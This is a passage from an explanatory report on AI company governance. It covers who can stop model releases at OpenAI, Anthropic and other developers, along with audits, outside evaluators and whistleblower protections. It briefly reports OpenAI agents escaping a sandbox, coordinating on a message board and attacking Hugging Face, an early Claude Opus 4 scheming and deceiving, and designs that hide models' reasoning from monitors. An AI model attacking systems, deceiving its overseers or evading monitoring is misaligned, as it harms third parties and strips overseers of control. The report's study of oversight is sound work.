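Brockman's concession was also cheap, since the $25 million was less than a thousandth of the value of his stake in OpenAI. Delays cost much more, and the publicly known ones mostly came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's staff had complained about security for years. Reuters reported that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, the month after the attack. The attack had made the old complaints much easier to believe. But the lawsuits, the political attention and the planned sale of shares had also given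 the company more reason to act, so the attack need not have changed anyone's mind about the merits of the complaints.

Publicity may work in a similar way. In early trading on the morning Axios published its November report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time. The fall may have had other causes. But if investors do react to leaks from staff, executives have a reason to deal with complaints before they reach a reporter, and also to tell fewer people about problems.

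Leaders also set limits on what staff may influence. When OpenAI employees objected to the company's work for the Pentagon, Altman told them they "don't get to weigh in on" military operations such as a strike on Iran, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Curi reported that researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, had complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. She also reported that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

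### Who leaves and who talks

Worried employees are more likely than others to leave and to speak publicly once they have left. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 300 are gravely worried. In a year, 10 per cent of the worried staff (30 people) and 5 per cent of the rest (135 people) leave. If 60 per cent of the worried leavers and 5 per cent of the others speak publicly, the public will hear from 18 worried people and about seven others. Nearly three-quarters of the accounts will come from the worried group, which makes up a tenth of the staff.

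Reporters can add to the imbalance because they are more likely to cover a resignation in protest than an ordinary career move. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year and published a mostly warm account, *Reflections on OpenAI*, on his site calv.info. He described research there as unusually bottom-up, with good ideas coming from anyone, and found more safety work than outsiders might guess. He was not on a safety team, so he was less likely than Robinson to see a warning go unheeded. Willison noted in a post with the same title that the company tripled in size while French-Owen was there, which put him among the longest-serving 30 per cent by the time he left. At a company growing that fast, most staff were not there two years earlier to see what happened to warnings.

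On the other hand, current employees risk their jobs and shares by speaking out, so the public may hear too little from worried people who stay. The messages among Coxon's colleagues suggest that Anthropic had many such employees, though a group chat about AI danger attracts people who already care about it.

Departures also change the mix of opinion inside a company. By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). If the most worried half of a team resigns, the remaining half will sound calmer even if nothing has improved. Altman gave the New Yorker a milder explanation for such departures, saying that his "vibes" didn't fit with much traditional AI safety work. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, has announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers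 hold their companies to safety commitments. In the announcement, she urged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their influence by staying.

Even plain facts can be hard to establish from such accounts. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). When a company spreads a team's work among other groups, the two sides may be describing the same change in different words.

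In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton predicted that a 2024 open letter from AI employees would work like a Rorschach test, with readers interpreting it according to their existing views. People who already feared AI would treat the letter as confirmation, and others would not.

No survey of all the staff at a frontier developer appears to be public. Such a survey would show how common these worries are, including among people who don't want to talk to reporters. It would be most useful if it covered whether staff had raised or held back a safety concern in the past year and what happened next, because employees whose managers listen to their worries are in a very different position from those whose managers respond by talking about the release date.

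## Boards, safety teams and outside checks: who can stop a release

An employee whose manager puts a release date ahead of a warning may still hope that someone more senior will step in. At OpenAI and Anthropic, written rules let several people and committees delay or stop a release. Few of them are publicly known to have used that power, and some could use it only with the help of the people they supervise.

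### From Altman's advisers to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises Altman before he decides on a release. The board can reverse his decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leaders appoint the members of the group that advises them.

In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the advisory group and that its leaders served one-year terms, to balance experience with fresh views. A short term may keep a chair from growing complacent, but she will soon need another job at the company, and the leaders whose plans she has questioned may decide which one. The group can't stop a release by itself, and OpenAI has not said how often Altman has rejected its advice.

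When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, who could therefore review his own decisions, and senior staff responsible for preparedness, safety and alignment. In September 2024, Altman left, Zico Kolter became chair, and only directors remained. This made the committee more independent but removed the members who knew most about the models.

The committee's present powers come partly from conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set in return for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can also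 remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit, can demand safeguards or halt a release even when a model has met the company's own risk thresholds.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that a contract will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The state can't veto the change, but it would have time to go to court.

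Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens these rules. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring. If the nonprofit's board concluded that the company's directors had neglected safety, most of its members would have to dismiss themselves from the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to give the nonprofit a second director who was not on the company's board. It had instead appointed two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

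The agreements also leave open what counts as a safety and security matter. Suppose testers want to move a launch from March to May. The directors must ignore the lost revenue if the company treats this as a safety decision, but they may consider investors if it treats it as a scheduling decision. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders can't tell who classifies such a case. Classification has mattered before, as when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

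### Two delays and an attack

In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter supplied some evidence the following May, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

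This is the best public evidence that a board committee at a frontier developer has delayed a release. Kolter gave it under oath, and even Not For Private Gain counted the power to halt releases among the promises OpenAI had kept. But he didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything they strongly opposed. Executives would find it much harder to accept a cancelled launch just before a share sale than a week's delay to finish a report.

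The agreements specifically mention halting releases, but OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could presumably have demanded a better sandbox if someone had told it about the agents' message board. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

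The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. A director who spends two days a month on the committee can't read thousands of test logs, so she has to rely on summaries from the people whose work she is checking. OpenAI has agreed to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore ask for its own analysts, but it isn't publicly known whether it has.

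Another weakness is that the rules the committee is meant to supervise are incomplete. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, doesn't specify safeguards for models with Critical capability, because the company planned to add them before any model reached that level. By early September 2026 OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical in computer security but hadn't updated the framework. It had said in August that it would, and had slowed training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them.

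California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the shorter framework it published in May 2026 to comply with state and European law. The coalition says this framework omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient and applies mostly to models released outside the company. If so, OpenAI could drop some of its most important internal checks without breaking the framework.

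### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Amodei shares release decisions with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. If both must agree, either can block a release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He knows the models well and is hard to intimidate, but he is judging work he helps lead. There is no public case of him refusing a release that Amodei wanted. When Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, it released the new model with extra protections.

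The board supervises both men, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders.

A group entitled to most of a board's seats can still fail to control its votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board as it stood in early October, before the company sold shares to the public. Four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, but one of the four had been empty since May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a representative of investors. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote.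 He would not have had it on questions where he had a conflict of interest, presumably including his own dismissal. The trustees could have secured a majority by filling the empty seat.

Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They can elect and remove directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but only the board can replace the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, which is probably true only indirectly, through the directors it elects. Anthropic's earlier charter required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose the step, but directors have duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees.

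### What Anthropic's share listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The sale gave thousands of new investors a financial interest in fast releases but very little power to demand them.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects a majority of directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, which is enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares. Employees receive a separate class of share that carries votes on a few specified matters.

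Founder control was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts of the filing and found no founder share in the first. The share has no expiry date. If the founders can't agree, it votes in the same proportions as everyone else's shares. Once most of them have left, the share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile investor's takeover of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, also reported that Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Most listed American companies reserve that committee for independent directors.

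Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic had already said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing gave a large role in such an override to the people the trust is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's staff forced their board to take Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar alliance of staff and founders at Anthropic might need only a vote. But the founders would need the support of employees, who could refuse it, and several employees have said publicly that they fear their own technology.

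The trustees may also lack the knowledge to challenge a technical decision. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan brings useful experience from an industry that has to show regulators a product is safe before selling it. But OpenAI's committee has a technical advantage in Kolter, who researches machine learning.

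The trust's only publicly known use of its power has been to choose directors. No public account credits it or the board with Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training in November. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The founders' voting control prevents investors from voting Amodei out, which made it easier for him to surprise them with a delay but would protect him equally well if he decided to speed up.

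### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At the other three developers, the founder or founders have final authority. The safety frameworks these companies published in 2025 describe some form of internal review, but none creates a body with as much formal independence as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee.

| Developer | Who reviews the risk | Who has ultimate control |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | The board of its parent, Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
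| Meta | Internal and outside experts, who report to senior decision-makers | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Staff whom the company makes responsible for particular risks | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX |

None of the three developers has described a case in which its reviewers stopped a release that its leaders wanted. A founder with a majority of votes can act on a warning faster than any committee, but his board can do little if he ignores it.

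### What a safety team needs

Directors can act only on what someone tells them, and at an AI company most of that comes from the safety team. How much the team finds depends on its resources. Suppose six testers have four weeks to examine each model, or 24 person-weeks. If managers lend two testers to a product group and shorten the testing period to three weeks, they halve the testing to 12 person-weeks without forbidding any test. The Superalignment team's shortage of chips had a similar effect. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices remained rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were unfair.

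The reporting line determines who can change the safety team's findings or punish the team for them. If the head of safety works for the head of research, the person with the most to lose from a delay writes her performance review. If she works for the chief executive, she can at least disagree with the head of research as an equal, but she still needs a way to reach the board when she disagrees with the chief executive. This is why researchers who studied bank risk officers looked at who the officers reported to.

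Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company reassigned him, without a public announcement, to work on AI reasoning. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only empowered person at the company with a safety-focused role. If so, reassigning one person at that point could have removed most of the safety staff's influence.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

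OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams that worked on long-term safety. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned as leader of its AGI Readiness team, the company disbanded the team and moved its staff to other departments. The team had studied how well OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, and Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which was meant to keep the company's work in line with its stated purpose. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August.

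What happened to the Preparedness team is less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, days after the company disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that leaders for computer security, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular dangers.

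A spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams, so the arrangement was not entirely new. The Preparedness team also kept losing its leaders. Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down within a year to build healthcare products. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months before moving to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. A new head needs time to learn which test results are odd and which executives will listen, and none of these three had much time in the job.

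Greg Brockman defended the latest change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a good argument for integration, since engineers can send a problem to a central safety team and stop thinking about it. A biologist who works beside the people training a model may see a dangerous result on the day it appears, and can suggest a fix before anyone has promised a launch date. Many companies have moved their security specialists into product teams for the same reason.

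But a specialist inside a product team may depend on its manager for her pay and next project, and she may come to share the team's impatience. With specialists spread across teams, there may also be nobody who sees all the results. One team might find that a model can break into servers, and another that it conceals its actions. Each result could look manageable until someone considers them together. The groups of students who failed to combine their clues had the same difficulty, even though they were sitting in one room. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

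The Hugging Face attack gives only limited support for having a central team, which is little help if observations don't reach it. Different groups at OpenAI had each noticed part of the problem, but nobody on the Preparedness team is known to have made the connection, even though the team still existed in May and June, when the agents were using their message board.

The Next Web suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI has since passed that test at least once. In September Jain, to whom OpenAI says the specialists report, publicly explained why the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so Jain was evidently involved in that costly decision. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and one good decision can't show whether the structure will work as well when there is less scrutiny.

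A company could keep some of the benefits of both designs by placing specialists inside the product teams, having the head of safety set their pay and promotions, and sending every serious finding to a small central group. OpenAI's account of its reporting lines is compatible with this arrangement, but the company has not said who sets the specialists' pay.

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed dividing responsibility for risk among three groups. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model that banks and many other large companies use. The first line is the research and product managers who create the risks and have to control them day to day. Specialists in the second line advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that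 tells the board whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

OpenAI's training teams belong to the first line, while its safety staff and advisory group belong mostly to the second. An internal auditor might pick 20 alarms that staff had dismissed in the past three months and trace who saw each one, what they checked and whom they told, but she would not test models. In early July 2026, such an audit could have found the alert of 27 June, and the auditor could have asked why responders who knew about the message board had let the test continue.

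Random sampling is good at finding common failures but not rare ones. If staff wrongly dismissed one alarm in ten, a random sample of 20 alarms would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If they wrongly dismissed one in 200, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. The auditor would therefore have to examine the most serious alarms separately.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. That would help a part-time committee like Kolter's, which otherwise learns about safety mainly from the managers it supervises. He acknowledges that audits slow work down, that management can capture the auditors, and that auditors may not recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in a field with few settled practices.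 An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests in its policy, but may not know whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

Many banks had all three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis and still took ruinous risks. Internal audit can't normally stop a release, but it gives the board a reason to do so.

### Outsiders with a desk and outsiders with a checklist

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and can examine its models before release. Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI announced its own version in November. Because these evaluators can see models during development, they could have spotted the trouble at OpenAI that summer, months before any public launch. But the company still decides which logs they read and whom they meet, and critics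 of OpenAI's scheme objected to these limits. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may also hesitate to write a report that would end that access.

No outside evaluator is publicly known to have the power to block a release at OpenAI or Anthropic, but evaluators can advise against one. In 2025 the research group Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it or even use it internally, because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's safety report and released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have released the early version without Apollo's advice, since the company's own staff had also found faults in it.

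Auditors usually come later and check whether a company has kept its own rules. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six technology companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its auditor would break its commitment without breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the auditor was the more important addition for them, provided that it can report bad news to someone other than the executives.

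Illinois has an audit law, and a company can't drop a legal duty as quietly as a voluntary one. But if the developer writes its own thresholds, an auditor who checks compliance with them may approve a weak policy that the company has followed perfectly. An audit can also come too late to stop a release. A developer that releases a major model every two months will make about six release decisions between yearly audits, and customers will already be using most of those models when the auditor arrives. An audit can still change later decisions, particularly if the company has to publish the findings or its directors must reply to them in writing.

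Boeing's certifiers worked for the company whose aircraft they approved, and AI auditors could face a milder form of the same conflict if the developer chooses and pays them. A regulator could reduce that conflict by assigning auditors, or by requiring developers to explain publicly why they replaced one. Neither change would give the auditor a veto, so someone at the company with the power to stop a release would still have to read the audit report and act on it.

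## Rules that protect or deter employees who speak up

Employees often see a danger before launch, when an auditor may not yet have arrived. Whether they can report it safely depends on the kind of danger and whom they tell.

Suppose Hanna, the tester from the earlier example, is testing a model that is very good at finding software flaws. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that criminals will get past its safeguards and use it in an attack that does $2 billion of damage. The chief executive has read her report and is going ahead with the release. As far as Hanna knows, the release is legal.

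### Complaining inside the company

OpenAI employees can raise concerns with their manager, the legal department or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, forbids retaliation and says that staff remain free to report to government agencies. In the same year, Anthropic gave its staff an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a channel would be of little use to an employee if the company had followed its policy but the policy was too weak.

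Anonymity may not protect an employee who reports a concern. If only four people have read the logs she describes, her managers can guess who wrote the report. She could leave out the details that identify her, but the report would probably be less convincing without them.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, rated seven developers on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can compare the promises in a published policy with the company's conduct, but they can't tell from it whether staff trust the hotline or what happens to the people who use it.

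### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hanna qualifies, but a product engineer who saw the same logs might not. An engineer who didn't qualify would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which covers suspected legal violations.

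Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that for SB 53 to protect a warning about a danger, the danger must also be able to cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The $2 billion attack Hanna fears is above that threshold, although a lawyer could dispute whether a 2 per cent chance is high enough to count. If she feared a 90 per cent chance of $600 million in damage and no casualties, her warning would not qualify, even though the expected loss would be $540 million instead of $40 million. She could still report a breach of SB 53 itself, for example if the company had ignored its own published safety framework.

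SB 53 lets Hanna take her warning to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Telling a journalist or an outside safety group is much riskier. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

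Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Hanna does not suspect a violation, so she would be safer describing the danger without disclosing the model's design.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell directors and officers about reports at least once a quarter. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports made to the state, which should give outsiders some idea of how often employees make them.

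### Reporting to the European Union

A release that breaks no American law could still breach the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but doesn't have to be right.

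If Hanna worked in her company's Paris office, she could report concerns internally or directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports. If the company dismissed her after she made a report, it would have to prove that it had done so for another reason. If she worked in California, she could still report concerns about a model on sale in Europe, but she would probably have trouble using European law to get her job back.

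Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects employees who go to the press. It protects them if earlier reports have not led to proper action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The second condition matters for a model due out next week, because companies and authorities normally have three months to tell an employee what they have done, and the model would be on sale for most of that time.

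### Shares and exit agreements

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which they earn over several years. When they leave, they normally keep the shares they have already earned, which are called vested shares, and they lose the unvested ones.

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and the accompanying documents said that those who refused could lose their vested equity. The agreements also barred people from revealing that they had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

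After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI removed the terms and released most former staff from their promises. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on corporate documents that contained it. Even if OpenAI never used the provision, it could still have silenced people, since few employees would risk most of their savings to find out whether the company would enforce it.

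In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other terms in OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up any rewards for reporting to the government and to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities. The commission's rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

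Anthropic had used a milder version. That month co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company, and that some agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal those promises. He said Anthropic would not enforce the promises against anyone who raised a safety concern.

These changes protect vested shares, but an employee who is dismissed still loses the unvested ones. Suppose Hanna has $2 million in vested shares and $600,000 in unvested ones, and thinks that speaking up carries a 30 per cent risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is $180,000, which is still large but well below the $780,000 she would face if the company could also take her vested shares. Curi reported that the most sought-after researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, so the employees a company most needs to keep may risk the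 least money by speaking up.

### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Several of OpenAI's current employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

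The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not use contracts or the threat of lost equity to prevent criticism about risk.
- They would create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise such concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

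OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable systems. It had dropped its exit terms the month before, which met part of the first principle, and its hotline met part of the second. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. Hanna might decide they had failed because the chief executive disagreed with her, and if that were enough, every overruled tester could publish confidential test results. The European directive has a similar rule, but a court can later decide whether the employee had reasonable grounds.

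### Dismissed over alleged leaks

OpenAI has twice dismissed employees who had criticized its safety or security, alleging that they had passed information to outsiders. In both cases the employees said the allegation was a pretext.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him, rather than just warning him, because of his security memo to the board. OpenAI denies that the memo was connected to his dismissal.

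On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood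 Research. A week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing secrets with outsiders or being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information. Their individual accounts of the dismissals differ:

| Employee | Reason the employee reports | Employee's answer |
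|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one email by mistake and reported it at once |

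Korbak said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves unclear what it objected to in her conduct. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, according to Geo News's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). It again denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

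The dismissals came during a dispute about how to build future models. Balesni and his colleagues wanted AI companies to agree not to adopt designs that would prevent people from reading a model's written reasoning. He had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have had a motive to suppress dissent, but this doesn't prove that they acted on it, because the three could have been persistent critics who were also careless with secrets.

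Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because they may have erased evidence of whether the researchers leaked anything. Korbak called such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can learn from a stolen phone. An independent investigator could still compare the three researchers with other employees who used Signal to discuss company work with outsiders. If OpenAI had tolerated this among employees who didn't criticise the company, its explanation would be harder to believe.

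The dismissals may make other OpenAI employees more cautious about speaking up, even if those employees don't know whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported, and that staff no longer knew where they stood. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Publishing the evidence could reassure staff if it is strong, but a company can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such evidence private, as thezvi acknowledged in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

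Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. Such a promise would be unwise without exceptions, because it would also protect employees who shared the design of a dangerous model.

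### What secrecy protects

The employees who accused OpenAI of weak security in recent years had a good argument for confidentiality. If China or a criminal group could benefit from stealing a model's design, it could also benefit from a copy a well-meaning researcher sent to a friend. Even a trustworthy friend may have a compromised phone. Similarly, a report on how agents escaped a sandbox is useful both to the people who have to repair it and to anyone who wants to help other agents escape.

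A leak can cause the danger it is meant to expose. If a company finds a design that makes models more capable but hides their reasoning, an employee who publishes the details to stop its use may teach rivals how to build it. Pachocki called The Information's report on Astra confused, but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Hanna can describe most of the risk without revealing such details. For example, she can tell the Attorney General that a safeguard failed in 12 of 200 tests without explaining how the model works or how to defeat the safeguard. Someone will eventually need the details to check her claim, but that person could be an official with a secure computer.

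Anthropic has tried to specify in advance what its employees may tell an outside safety group. According to the Hindustan Times article, when the company agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its own employees to share information with them except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. The exceptions limit what METR can examine, but Anthropic's researchers have a better idea of what they may share. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. Such rules would also help the company, because an employee who had broken a clear written rule would find it harder to call her dismissal a pretext.

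### The bill in Congress

In May 2025 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Senate referred to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Hanna would therefore not have to show that the attack she feared could cause $1 billion in damage.

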